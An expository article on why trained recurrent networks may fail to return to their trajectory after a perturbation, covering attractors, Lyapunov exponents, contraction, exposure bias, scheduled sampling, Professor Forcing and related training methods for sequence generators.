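# Stability of recurrent networks under perturbation: why some trained networks cannot return to their path

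## What it means for a recurrent network to return to its path

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The state is the network's only record of what came before, so a disturbance that changes it can affect every later step. Often the effect dies out quickly, but sometimes it never does, and the network continues on a different path even though its weights have not changed.

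The rule that produces each state is

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where hₜ is the state at step t, xₜ is the input at that step, and f is a function whose parameters were set in training. A basic version is hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ). Here W and U are matrices of weights, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Once training is over, f stays fixed, and running the network means applying it again and again.

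A state made of N numbers is a point in an N-dimensional state space, which contains every value the state could take. The sequence of points the network passes through is its trajectory. A perturbation is a brief or sustained disturbance to the input or the state, after which the network runs as before. The network recovers if its trajectory returns to the one it would have followed undisturbed. We can test for recovery by running two copies of the network on the same inputs, disturbing one, and measuring the distance between their states from then on. If the distance goes to zero, the disturbed copy has recovered.

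### Attractors and basins

If the input x stays constant, some states may map to themselves, so that s = f(s, x). A network that starts exactly on one of these fixed points stays there. There may also be cycles, which are loops of states that the network goes through repeatedly. Recovery depends on how the network behaves near these states. An attractor is a fixed point, cycle or more complicated set of states that draws in nearby trajectories. A repeller sends them away in every direction. A saddle draws them in along some directions and sends them away along others.

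Each attractor has a basin of attraction. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) defines the basin of a fixed point as the set of starting states that converge to it when f is applied repeatedly under one constant input. If a single basin covers the whole state space, the effect of any brief disturbance eventually wears off. If there are two or more attractors under the same input (multistability), boundaries separate their basins, and a disturbance that pushes the state across a boundary has a permanent effect.

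### How a small deviation grows or shrinks

Suppose two copies of a network receive the same input x, but one is at state h and the other at h + δ, where δ is a small deviation. After one step, their states differ by f(h + δ, x) − f(h, x), which is approximately Jδ. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. The approximation leaves out terms of order δ², so it holds only while the deviation is small.

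In the basic tanh network, the Jacobian Jₜ is the weight matrix W with each row multiplied by 1 − h², where h is the new value of that row's unit. This factor is the slope of tanh, which is almost flat near +1 and −1. A unit near either value therefore passes on very little of any deviation, whereas a unit near zero passes on nearly all of the deviation it receives through W.

Over many steps the Jacobians multiply:

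δₜ ≈ Jₜ Jₜ₋₁ … J₁ δ₀

The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate of growth in this product, (1/t) ln(|δₜ| / |δ₀|) as t becomes very large. A network with N state variables has N exponents, since a deviation may grow in one direction and shrink in another. The largest exponent usually determines whether the network returns to its path, because a random deviation nearly always has some component in the fastest-growing direction.

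In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) estimated the exponents of networks receiving input, which is how people mostly use them. Their method follows a set of perpendicular deviations through the Jacobians and records how much each one stretches. It makes the deviations perpendicular again at every step so that they do not all align with the fastest-growing direction. They also simulated a tanh network from ten starting states under the same input sequence. When the largest exponent was negative, the network's eventual activity did not depend on where it had started. When it was positive, the runs stayed apart and their spread fluctuated irregularly. This behavior is chaotic, meaning that the states remain bounded and never repeat, and tiny differences grow exponentially. With an exponent near zero, some deviations kept roughly their original size for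 many steps.

The exponent is a long-run average, so even when it is negative, a deviation can grow a good deal before it shrinks. It also describes only infinitesimal deviations, so a network may have a negative exponent on every path it normally follows and still fail to recover from a large enough perturbation.

### One unit, worked by hand

A network with a single unit is enough to show this. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, uses a tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2:

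hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

where uₜ is the input, now a single number. With no input, a fixed point must satisfy s = tanh(2s). There are three solutions: 0, about +0.957 and about −0.957. The Jacobian is just the slope 2(1 − hₜ²). At 0 it equals 2, so a small deviation doubles at every step and the fixed point is unstable. At ±0.957 it is about 0.17, so a small deviation shrinks to a sixth of its size at every step, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of −1.79. The two outer states are attractors. Positive starting states belong to the basin of one, negative starting states to the basin of the other, and 0 is the boundary.

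A unit resting at +0.957 receives an input for one step, after which the input returns to zero. During that step, the sum inside the tanh is 1.915 plus the input. An input of −1.8 makes the sum 0.115 and the new state about +0.11. An input of −2.0 makes the sum −0.085 and the new state about −0.08.

| Step | State after a pulse of −1.8 | State after a pulse of −2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pulse | 0.96 | 0.96 |
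| Pulse | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| 1 step later | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| 2 steps later | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| 3 steps later | 0.69 | −0.57 |
| 4 steps later | 0.88 | −0.81 |
| 5 steps later | 0.94 | −0.93 |
| 7 steps later | 0.96 | −0.96 |

The two pulses differ by about a tenth, and the states just after them by 0.2. Seven steps on, one unit is back where it began and the other has settled at −0.957, where it will stay until some later input moves it. The dividing line is a pulse of about −1.915, which would put the state exactly on 0. (A sustained input is a different matter, since it can remove one of the attractors altogether.)

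The recovering trajectory also shows why an average rate can mislead. Suppose two copies of the unit start very close together near +0.11. Over the next three steps the slopes are about 1.90, 1.64 and 1.05, so the distance between the copies grows by a factor of about 3.3, the product of the slopes. Then the slopes fall below one, and after six steps the distance is about 6% of its original value.

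The same geometry appears in networks too large to work out by hand. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrived on three input lines, and each of three outputs had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own line. A numerical search of the state space found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. Sussillo and Barak then picked one transition between two memories and gradually raised the pulse strength from 0 to 1. Stronger pulses brought the trajectory closer to a saddle, until it crossed to the other attractor. This saddle arose through training and plays the same role as 0 in the single unit.

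### Contraction, and what it costs

If the recurrent weight is 0.5 instead of 2, the slope is 0.5(1 − hₜ²), which never exceeds one half. The distance between two copies of the unit given the same input therefore at least halves at every step, whatever that input is and wherever the copies start. With no input, the only fixed point is 0, and the unit returns to it after a pulse of any strength because there is no basin boundary to cross. For example, a pulse of −2.0 sends the unit from 0 to −0.96, and within ten steps it is less than 0.001 from 0.

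A contracting network returns to its path after a perturbation because any two states driven by the same input move closer together at each step. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, define a stable network as one where each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some λ below 1. They note that a tanh network meets this definition if its weight matrix W has a norm below 1, meaning that W by itself shortens every vector. *R2DN* (2025), which builds contracting networks, uses a looser definition that lets distances grow at first by a bounded factor as long as they then decay exponentially. It also points out that contraction has an advantage over older notions of stability, because its definition refers to no particular fixed point or trajectory. One can therefore establish contraction without knowing where the network will go.

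Jaeger introduced a related but weaker property, the echo state property. A network has it if the infinite history of inputs uniquely determines the present state. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) describes such a network as forgetting its starting state and ending up on one trajectory, possibly a very complicated one, in response to a given input. Contraction implies the echo state property, but the property can also hold without contraction, and it depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Jaeger observes that even the unit with weight 2 has it if the inputs always lie between 3 and 4, because tanh is then flat enough at every step to pull all states together.

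Many commonly used recurrent networks are not guaranteed to return to their path. The gated recurrent unit, for example, is a common design that uses learned gates to control how much of its state it overwrites. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) points out that two copies of a standard gated recurrent unit that start from different states may never converge, even if they receive the same inputs.

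Making every network contract would have a drawback, because contraction erases information along with errors. If the unit with weight 0.5 starts at +0.957 or at −0.957, the two cases are practically indistinguishable after ten steps. Miller and Hardt derive a bound on how far back inputs can noticeably affect the state of a contracting network. For the unit with weight 0.5 and inputs no larger than 1, the formula implies that the last eight inputs determine the state to within 0.01. The unit with weight 2 can hold one bit for as long as its inputs stay small, but only because it has a second attractor.

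A third update sits between these two:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + uₜ

A unit whose state is the running total of its inputs has no tanh, and its slope is exactly 1 everywhere. It keeps the contribution of every input without fading, but it keeps every error too. If one input is too low by 0.1, the state stays too low by 0.1. Because errors neither grow nor shrink, the Lyapunov exponent is zero. Independent random errors accumulate roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so errors of typical size 0.01 add up to a typical deviation of 1 after 10,000 steps.

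### Four ways of failing to recover

In the simplest failure, deviations grow. If a unit with weight 2 is balanced at 0, a nudge of 0.001 doubles at each step until the state is close to one of the attractors. Larger networks may never settle. In a chaotic network, the state stays within bounds but nearby trajectories keep separating, so even a rounding error in the computer's arithmetic eventually puts the network on a completely different course.

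Alternatively, the disturbance may carry the state into another basin. The unit resting at +0.957 has a strongly negative exponent, and it has one again after the pulse of −2.0 moves it to −0.957, so every small deviation from either state shrinks. Measurements close to these states therefore can't reveal the danger, which depends on how far away the boundary is and how large the disturbances are likely to be. A network that stores information in its attractors also writes to memory by crossing such boundaries, and its update rule treats an intended pulse and noise the same way.

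Deviations along a neutral direction neither grow nor shrink, so the state stays displaced. The running total has only one direction, which is neutral. Other networks have one neutral direction among many, and the standard example is a network that produces a steady oscillation with nothing to set its timing. If the state is pushed off the cycle, it returns to the cycle and repeats the same pattern, but it may stay a little ahead of or behind its original path.

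The last kind of failure involves the output, which is a function of the network's state. Training fits that function only on the states that occur in training, so the output can be wrong if a disturbance moves the state elsewhere. This does no lasting harm as long as the inputs come from outside, because a contracting network will return to states like those in training. But if the output becomes the next input, a bad output can disturb the state again.

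### Running on its own output

Many networks generate sequences, such as text, music or weather forecasts. The usual way to train them is teacher forcing, a term that Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced in 1989. At each training step, the network receives the true previous value, even if its last prediction was wrong, and predicts the next one. When the trained network generates a sequence, no true values are available, so it receives its own last output as input. This is called closed-loop generation, and each error becomes part of the next input.

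There are good reasons to train with teacher forcing. *Controllable AI* (2026), which describes generative models in the language of control theory, explains that all the true prefixes of a sequence are available in advance, so a model can learn from every position in parallel. If a model trained on its own outputs from the start, its early predictions would be close to random and the training signal extremely noisy. The paper also notes that teacher forcing is still the most popular method for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that the loss minimised in these stages does not depend on the model's own generation.

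Closing the loop creates a new dynamical system. Let g be the function that turns the state into a prediction. Under teacher forcing, the update is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁), where y is the true sequence. In closed loop, it is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, g(hₜ₋₁)). A deviation in the old state then reaches the new state by two routes, directly through f and indirectly through the prediction that f receives as input. The indirect route adds a second term to the Jacobian, the sensitivity of f to its input multiplied by the slope of g. Contraction of f limits only the term from the direct route.

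Feeding predictions back as input can make even the unit with weight 0.5 unstable. Suppose the training signal is constantly zero and the prediction is w times the state. Under teacher forcing, the unit stays at 0 and correctly predicts 0, so the training error is zero for every w. When the prediction replaces the training signal as input, the update becomes hₜ = tanh((0.5 + w)hₜ₋₁). If w is 0.2, the effective weight is 0.7 and the unit still returns to 0 after any perturbation. If w is 1.5, the effective weight is 2, and the network becomes the unit with two attractors and an unstable state at 0. An error of 0.001 then grows to about 0.95 within a dozen steps. This example is contrived, and a sensible fitting procedure would choose w = 0.

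Saqib and Padoan (2026), in *The internal model principle in reservoir computing*, give a less contrived example. In reservoir computing, the recurrent part of the network stays fixed and training fits only a linear output, or readout. Their reservoir has three linear state variables and receives a sine wave. While the true wave drives it, the state settles onto a plane in the three-dimensional state space. Training requires the readout to be correct only on that plane, so its slope in the direction leading off the plane is a free parameter. Every value of this parameter gives a readout with zero training error. If the parameter is above about 17.6, deviations from the plane grow once the network's prediction replaces the true wave as input, and the prediction diverges.

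In practice, the short stretch at the beginning of the training data, before the state reaches the plane, determines the parameter. When the reservoir started from all zeros, the fitted predictor was unstable at every training length tested. Starting from a certain state well off the plane made the predictor stable once training lasted eight time units or more. The error on the training signal, a standard measure of success, would have given little warning of the instability. Even with a stable slope off the plane, deviations within the plane neither grow nor shrink when the readout is exact, and a small disturbance that keeps repeating at the sine wave's frequency produces an error that grows without limit.

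The same thing happens with a large nonlinear network and a harder signal. Lu, Hunt and Ott (2018), in *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning*, trained a reservoir of 2,000 units to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic. They compared two versions that differed only in input strength, 0.012 and 0.014, and fitted a readout for each. In closed loop, both forecasts followed the true signal for roughly ten time units. Any error grows in a chaotic system, so no forecast could have followed it much longer, and the fair test is whether the output keeps behaving like the Lorenz system afterwards. The output did so with the stronger input, but with the weaker input it settled into a repeating pattern that does not belong to the Lorenz attractor.

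To explain the difference, Lu and colleagues separated deviations along the set of states the network had visited under true input from deviations off that set. Deviations along the set should grow, because the Lorenz system is chaotic and a faithful copy must be too, but deviations off it must shrink for the network to return. The largest exponent for deviations off the set passed through zero at an input strength of about 0.013, between the strengths used in the two versions. The group concludes that whether a readout is suitable depends on both how well it fits the visited states and how it behaves near them, and teacher forcing measures only the fit.

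*To predict or to persist* (2026) reports the problem in a numerical model of a reservoir made of quantum bits. When the readout was fitted on teacher-forced states, the closed loop either collapsed onto a fixed point or left the target trajectory. The researchers also fitted readouts on states collected while the reservoir ran partly on its own output, and their selection procedure chose one of these readouts in all 24 runs. This mismatch between the true histories a network receives in training and the histories it produces itself during generation is called exposure bias.

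## The view that training never shows the network the way back

Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use, and its existence alone doesn't show that it explains why a network fails to recover. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known argument that the mismatch explains this failure.

"Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks" covers networks that write a sentence one token (a word or other symbol from a fixed list) at a time, with each token becoming an input to the next step. If the network picks a wrong token, it may end up in "a part of the state space it has never seen at training time". Training has adjusted the weights to give good outputs on the states that the training sentences lead to, but it hasn't determined what the output should be in other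 states. A second wrong token is then more likely than the first was. The network can't change earlier tokens, so the errors accumulate.

The argument can hold even when the update rule f is stable. In Saqib and Padoan's reservoir, for example, the instability came from the readout's slope away from the states that true inputs produce. Bengio and colleagues' remedy is to let the network enter unfamiliar states during training and teach it what to do there.

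### How mistakes compound

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, had already quantified the damage. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, tested learners on a car-racing video game, among other tasks. The learner's steering determines what it sees next, so if the car drifts toward the edge of the road, the learner soon sees views that are missing from the expert's recordings.

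Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows. A task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

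Now suppose that ε is the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the first bound allows an extra cost of 10, and the second allows 0.1 if u is 1. A learner can reach 10 by making all its mistakes at the first step, in 10% of runs. Its error rate averaged over 100 steps is still 0.001, but if every step from the mistake onward costs 1, the expected extra cost is 10% of 100.

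Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to sequence generation. Its expected number of mistakes in closed loop is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε

or about 4.7 for the same values. The formula fits a network that has to keep repeating one bit and accidentally flips it with probability ε. Under teacher forcing, each accident costs one mistake, because the true bit returns as the next input. In closed loop, the network repeats the wrong bit until another accident flips it back, and in a very long sequence it is wrong about half the time. Nothing amplifies the error here. It simply persists, like an error in a running total, and persistence is enough to make the cost grow as T².

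The better bound requires someone who can tell the learner the right action in the states it reaches, and an expert that can recover from those states. If the expert needs five steps that count as errors to get back, u is about 5 and the bound rises to 0.5. An expert whose rule is to repeat the last bit would also repeat a wrong bit, so u is as large as T and the second bound is no better than the first. In 2020, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that in the worst case the learner's shortfall still grows with the square of the number of steps, even if it can query the expert at every state it visits. The two bounds also use values of ε measured on different states. A learner that errs once in 1,000 steps on the expert's states may err much more often on the states it reaches itself, so the drop from 10 to 0.1 is not a forecast of what retraining would achieve.

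Ross and colleagues' own method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing states by running the learner. First the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state along the way. The learner retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and it assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. DAgger nevertheless beat earlier methods at the racing game and at *Super Mario Bros.*

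### Scheduled sampling

A text generator is usually trained without an expert to show what should follow a mistaken prefix (a prefix is the sequence of tokens so far). Its training data contain only true continuations of true prefixes. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed, works with these data alone.

At each training step, a coin flip selects the next input. With probability p it is the true previous token, and otherwise it is a token that the network has just produced. The target is the true next token in both cases. An untrained network produces near-random tokens, so p starts high and falls with the number of updates i. Bengio and colleagues give three schedules:

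- Linear: p = max(pₘᵢₙ, k − ci), where c sets the slope
- Exponential: p = kⁱ, with k below 1
- Inverse sigmoid: p = k / (k + exp(i/k)), with k at least 1

The last one holds p near its starting value for a while before lowering it. With k = 1,000, p is still 0.99 after 2,300 updates and reaches 0.5 after about 6,900.

For image captioning, the researchers trained a network of 512 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a gated design, on 75,000 images. Scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6 on held-out images. CIDEr, another overlap score, rose from 89.5 to 92.1, while a third score barely moved. The method also helped the team win a major captioning competition in 2015. When the network received only its own tokens from the beginning of training, BLEU-4 fell to 11.2. Randomly choosing between the correct tokens and the network's own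 once per sentence, instead of once per token, worked about as badly.

As a control, Bengio and colleagues replaced the network's own tokens with tokens picked uniformly at random, which gave scores of 29.2 on BLEU-4 and 90.9 on CIDEr. Random tokens produced about a fifth of the BLEU-4 gain and more than half of the CIDEr gain. Practice on the network's own mistakes did better than practice on arbitrary ones, as the argument predicts, but part of the benefit came simply from disturbing the inputs.

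The gain also depended on the schedule. As the researchers made it more aggressive, CIDEr rose gradually to 92.1, then dropped abruptly to 89.6 and kept falling, according to their reply to reviewers on NeurIPS's page for *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

In parsing, where the network writes out the grammatical structure of a sentence, accuracy (the F1 score) rose from 86.5 to 88.1. The training set had only 40,000 sentences, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the method had reduced overfitting or the mismatch. In the speech task, the network had to label each short frame of a recording. These results are the most informative because they include error rates both with true previous labels and in closed loop.

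| Probability of a true input during training | Error with true previous labels (%) | Error in closed loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (teacher forcing) | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0 | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| Falls from 0.25 to 0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| Always 0 | 34.6 | 35.8 |

Teacher forcing gave by far the best predictions when the network was fed true labels and by far the worst when it ran on its own predictions. Lowering p, the probability of feeding in the true label during training, almost closed this gap, but mostly because the network lost its ability to use correct labels. Bengio and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained only on its own predictions learns to rely on the sound and effectively ignore those predictions.

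### Huszár's objection

Scheduled sampling sometimes feeds the network its own predicted token instead of the true one, but the target is still the token that followed the true prefix. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this mismatch keeps the network from learning the true distribution, even with unlimited data.

He considered sequences of two symbols, x₁ and x₂, with true distribution P and network distribution Q. If the network receives the true first symbol, training pushes its next prediction toward P(x₂|x₁), which is correct. If it receives its own sample instead, that sample has no connection with the true second symbol, so training pushes the prediction toward P(x₂), the overall frequency of second symbols. The full objective is

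KL[P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)] + p · E₁ KL[P(x₂|x₁) ‖ Q(x₂|x₁)] + (1 − p) · E₂ KL[P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂|x₁)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same. E₁ is an average over true first symbols, and E₂ is an average over first symbols sampled from the network.

Suppose half of all sequences are AA and the other half BB. A correct network always repeats its first symbol. With p = 0.5, half of the training cases teach the network that A follows A, and the other half that A and B are equally likely after A. The best network under this objective repeats the first symbol with probability 0.75, so a quarter of the sequences it generates are AB or BA, which never occur in the data. As p approaches zero, that share rises to half. Statisticians call such an objective inconsistent, because even a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data doesn't learn the true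 distribution.

Huszár argues that, in the limit, the ideal recurrent network would use its state only to count positions and would ignore the content of the prefix. Such a network would recover from its mistakes, because an output error can do harm only by becoming the next input, which this network ignores. But it would also be unable to make the end of a sentence agree with the beginning.

Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling won the captioning competition because training stopped before it converged, and that the improvement was something of a coincidence. He attributed the original problem to the loss function. Standard training minimizes KL[P ‖ Q], which penalizes a network heavily for missing anything that occurs in the data but only lightly for producing things that don't. The network therefore spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces nonsense. If he is right, showing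 the network more states would not fix the problem.

Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) accept in *Professor Forcing* that scheduled sampling is inconsistent. They reply that it does make networks more robust, and suggest that teacher forcing needs fixing or replacing.

Korakakis and Vlachos (2021) tested this more directly in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, using a method that divides the credit for each output word between the source sentence and the words already written. Networks trained with scheduled sampling relied less on the words they had already written, as Huszár had predicted. Korakakis and Vlachos think this is good for translation, because those words may be wrong but the source sentence stays the same. This seems right, and it may explain why scheduled sampling also did well in captioning, parsing and speech,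 where an outside input determines much of the answer. It gives little reason to expect the same benefit for a network that has only its own output to go on.

Even in translation, scheduled sampling made networks worse at continuing a correct prefix. Korakakis and Vlachos measured BLEU for German-to-English networks given their own prefixes, as in normal use, and then the true ones. Compared with teacher forcing, scheduled sampling raised an LSTM network's score on its own prefixes from 26.7 to 27.4 but lowered its score on true prefixes from 28.7 to 23.6. A transformer, which looks back over all previous tokens instead of carrying a single state, showed the same pattern. They treated the loss as forgetting and added a penalty on changes to the weights that matter most for true prefixes, which raised the LSTM's score on its own prefixes to 28.0.

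Other work addresses the mismatch between the words a network has written and the next word it is trained to produce. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, give the example of a network that should write "The cat purrs" but writes "The dog barks". Scheduled sampling then raises the probability of "purrs" after "dog", although the mistake was to write "dog". Choosing a single best word blocks the gradient, so the later error can't correct the earlier step. Goyal and colleagues let the gradient through by passing the next step a weighted average of all words, dominated by the best one. On German-to-English translation, BLEU rose from 19.1 with standard training to 19.9 with scheduled sampling and 20.6 with their best variant. Scheduled sampling also trains the network to produce each word at exactly its position in the reference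 sentence. *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) uses a loss function that allows words to align with different positions.

### Professor Forcing

In Professor Forcing, Lamb and colleagues keep the targets unchanged and run the same network once under teacher forcing and once in closed loop. A second network, the discriminator, receives the sequence of states and outputs from each run and is trained to identify which mode produced it. The generating network is trained both to predict the true next value under teacher forcing and to make its closed-loop run indistinguishable to the discriminator from a teacher-forced one. Because the discriminator processes whole sequences, it can detect a slow drift that is invisible in any single prediction. This avoids Huszár's objection in principle, since a network that had learned the true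 distribution would behave the same way in both modes and need no further correction.

Lamb and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence for the first half of Bengio and colleagues' argument. They trained a network on recordings of chanting monks and mapped its states at step 500. With ordinary teacher forcing, the closed-loop states occupied a region clearly separate from the teacher-forced ones. With Professor Forcing, the regions largely overlapped, and the average distance between states from the two modes fell from 22.8 to 16.4.

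Professor Forcing also improved the output. Twenty-nine listeners rated the chanting samples from 1 to 3, and the average rose from 1.30 to 2.20. The handwriting networks trained on stretches of 50 pen movements, or a few letters, and then generated 1,000. In 768 blind comparisons, volunteers preferred the Professor Forcing sample 77% of the time. Training took three times as long in a test on text. The method made no difference for word-level text, or for speech when the training sequences were shorter than 100 steps, which is consistent with an error that needs time to build up. These tests show that the network strayed less, but not that it could recover, because none of them pushed the state away and measured whether it came back.

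### Motion that drifts or freezes

Unlike a translation network, a network that generates human movement from a short opening clip has no source sentence to guide it. It predicts each pose from the previous ones, and small errors quickly lead to unrealistic poses or to a figure that stops moving. When the figure freezes, the network has settled on a fixed point near the average pose. The closed loop is in a sense very stable there, but it has converged to the wrong attractor.

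Fragkiadaki, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Recurrent Network Models for Human Dynamics*, trained a network to predict the clean next pose from input poses with added random noise. They began with no noise and gradually increased it. A network that fits such examples maps nearby poses to roughly the same next pose, so deviations within the range of the noise tend to shrink.

The unit with weight 0.5 is a simple example of this effect. Without noise, its state and target both stay at 0, so any readout weight w fits. Noise on the input moves the state away from 0 while the target stays at 0, so only w = 0 fits.

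Fragkiadaki and colleagues found that noise alone was not enough. They trained two designs with it, and only the one with extra layers before and after the recurrent part kept generating realistic motion. The plain LSTM network soon converged to the mean pose.

*On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* (Martinez, Black and Romero, 2017) lists other drawbacks. The noise schedule is hard to tune, the noise makes the first predicted frames jump, and the validation error tends to be lowest before the noise begins, so it can't be used to choose the best network. (*Spatio-temporal Manifold Learning for Human Motions via Long-horizon Modeling* (2019) later avoided the last problem by starting with noise and reducing it.) Martinez and colleagues instead fed their network two seconds of true motion and then only its own predictions, both in training and in use. This is close to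 the training method that failed in captioning, though here each sequence began with a long stretch of true motion.

Compared with feeding true poses throughout, it made predictions worse at 80 milliseconds in all four activities examined in detail, and better at 400 milliseconds in three. For walking, the error in joint angles rose from 0.44 to 0.92 at the shorter horizon and fell from 1.34 to 1.20 at the longer one. But repeating the last true pose as the prediction beat both methods at every horizon in all four activities. Distance from the true motion is thus a poor test of recovery here, since a network can score well by freezing, which researchers want to avoid.

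Zhou, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Auto-Conditioned Recurrent Networks for Extended Complex Human Motion Synthesis*, tested whether a generated figure keeps moving. Their training alternates five true frames with five of the network's own. These fixed blocks regularly make the network continue from several of its own outputs in a row, whereas independent coin flips often bring a true frame back sooner. When both versions used the same LSTM architecture and were trained on Indian dance, the standard network froze permanently after about 60 frames, or one second. The alternating version sometimes stalled briefly but kept going for more than 300 seconds, although no training clip exceeded 30 seconds. Scheduled sampling lasted longer than two competing methods but eventually froze too.

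The two LSTM networks differed only in their training, so the result is strong evidence that exposure to its own output during training can keep a network generating motion. Zhou and colleagues could not prove that the motion would continue indefinitely, and the only disturbances in their experiment were the network's own errors.

### Training on self-made histories in 2025 and 2026

The idea has since spread well beyond recurrent networks. Many current generators store their past outputs instead of compressing them into one state, but they still generate from their own outputs. In video generation, Self Forcing makes the model produce a whole clip during training, with each chunk based on the earlier generated ones. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) describes the procedure and notes that the gradient stops at each chunk boundary to limit computation. An error in a late chunk therefore can't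 correct the earlier chunk that caused it, much like the "dog" that led to "barks". The loss compares the distribution of generated clips with a target distribution, so it doesn't require the model to produce one particular true frame after earlier errors.

For language models, on-policy distillation comes closest to DAgger. A student model writes its own answer, and a teacher model supplies next-token targets at every prefix the student reaches. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses this method to restore reasoning ability in models whose weights have been compressed to very few bits, and traces the idea to both DAgger and scheduled sampling. On-policy distillation fixes the fault Huszár found, because the target depends on the prefix the student wrote. It still assumes that the expert, here the teacher, can continue sensibly from a bad start. In *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*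 (2026), a single model is both student and teacher, and as the teacher it is also given the reference answer or a correct line of reasoning.

Training a network on its own outputs takes more time and is not always necessary. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that training on the student model's own answers gives better results than training on fixed ones but is usually slower. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), well-tuned training on the teachers' answers did about as well as training on the student's. How much accumulated errors matter seems to depend on the kind of data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that they may matter little in text, but reports a considerable drop in quality when its audio model ran on its own predictions.

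*RAE-AR* (2026) still adds noise to the inputs of an image generator to narrow the gap between training and use. Of all these methods, *SOAR* (2026) is perhaps the most literal attempt to show a model the way back. It works on diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. It uses the model's own run to construct states off the usual path, then explicitly trains the model to correct them.

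Removing the mismatch between training and use doesn't remove every fault. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points out that shifting colors and blur still persist in generated video. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) makes a more basic objection about networks that predict the consequences of actions so that a planner can choose among them. According to its analysis, training on sequences the network generates itself reduces errors near the states in the data but leaves errors elsewhere unchanged, so predictions improve but the planner succeeds no more often.

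The proof assumes that the dangerous states appear neither in the true sequences nor in those the network generates. This assumption is strong if the network's only disturbances are its own small errors, because its training runs will contain many of the states those errors lead to. It is much more plausible when a planner searches for unusual actions, or when a faulty sensor puts the state in a region that no training run reached.

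## The view that the learned dynamics amplify deviations and should be made stable by design

On this view, a network running on its own output will always make errors, and the damage comes from an update rule f that magnifies them. Ordinary training rewards good predictions but does not limit how much f can amplify a small difference. Training on more states guarantees nothing about the states it misses, so the alternative is to restrict f so that deviations shrink everywhere, including in those states.

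### Chaos in a gated network

*A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2016) showed how far this stretching can go in an LSTM. An LSTM carries two vectors, a cell that stores information and an output that the rest of the network reads. Gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much of the old cell to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on. Laurent and von Brecht set all the inputs to zero and let the state evolve. Their first example had two units, and so four state variables, with random integer weights. Most starting states led to the same attractor, a fractal whose structure repeats under magnification.

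They then made 100,000 copies of one starting state, shifting each component by at most 10⁻⁷. After 200 steps, the copies had spread over essentially the whole attractor. Two states on the attractor that began 10⁻⁷ apart stayed close for about 50 steps and then separated. Growth from 10⁻⁷ to about 1 over 50 steps implies a Lyapunov exponent of roughly 0.3, so making the initial difference a thousand times smaller would delay the separation by only about 20 steps.

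Two units with large random weights are weak evidence about trained networks, so they repeated the test on a 228-unit LSTM that they had trained to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a corpus of a million words. With the inputs at zero, two trajectories that started within 10⁻⁷ of each other stayed close for a while and then separated, and neither settled into a repeating pattern over 1,600 steps. But with real text as input, two states that started far apart converged after about 70 steps.

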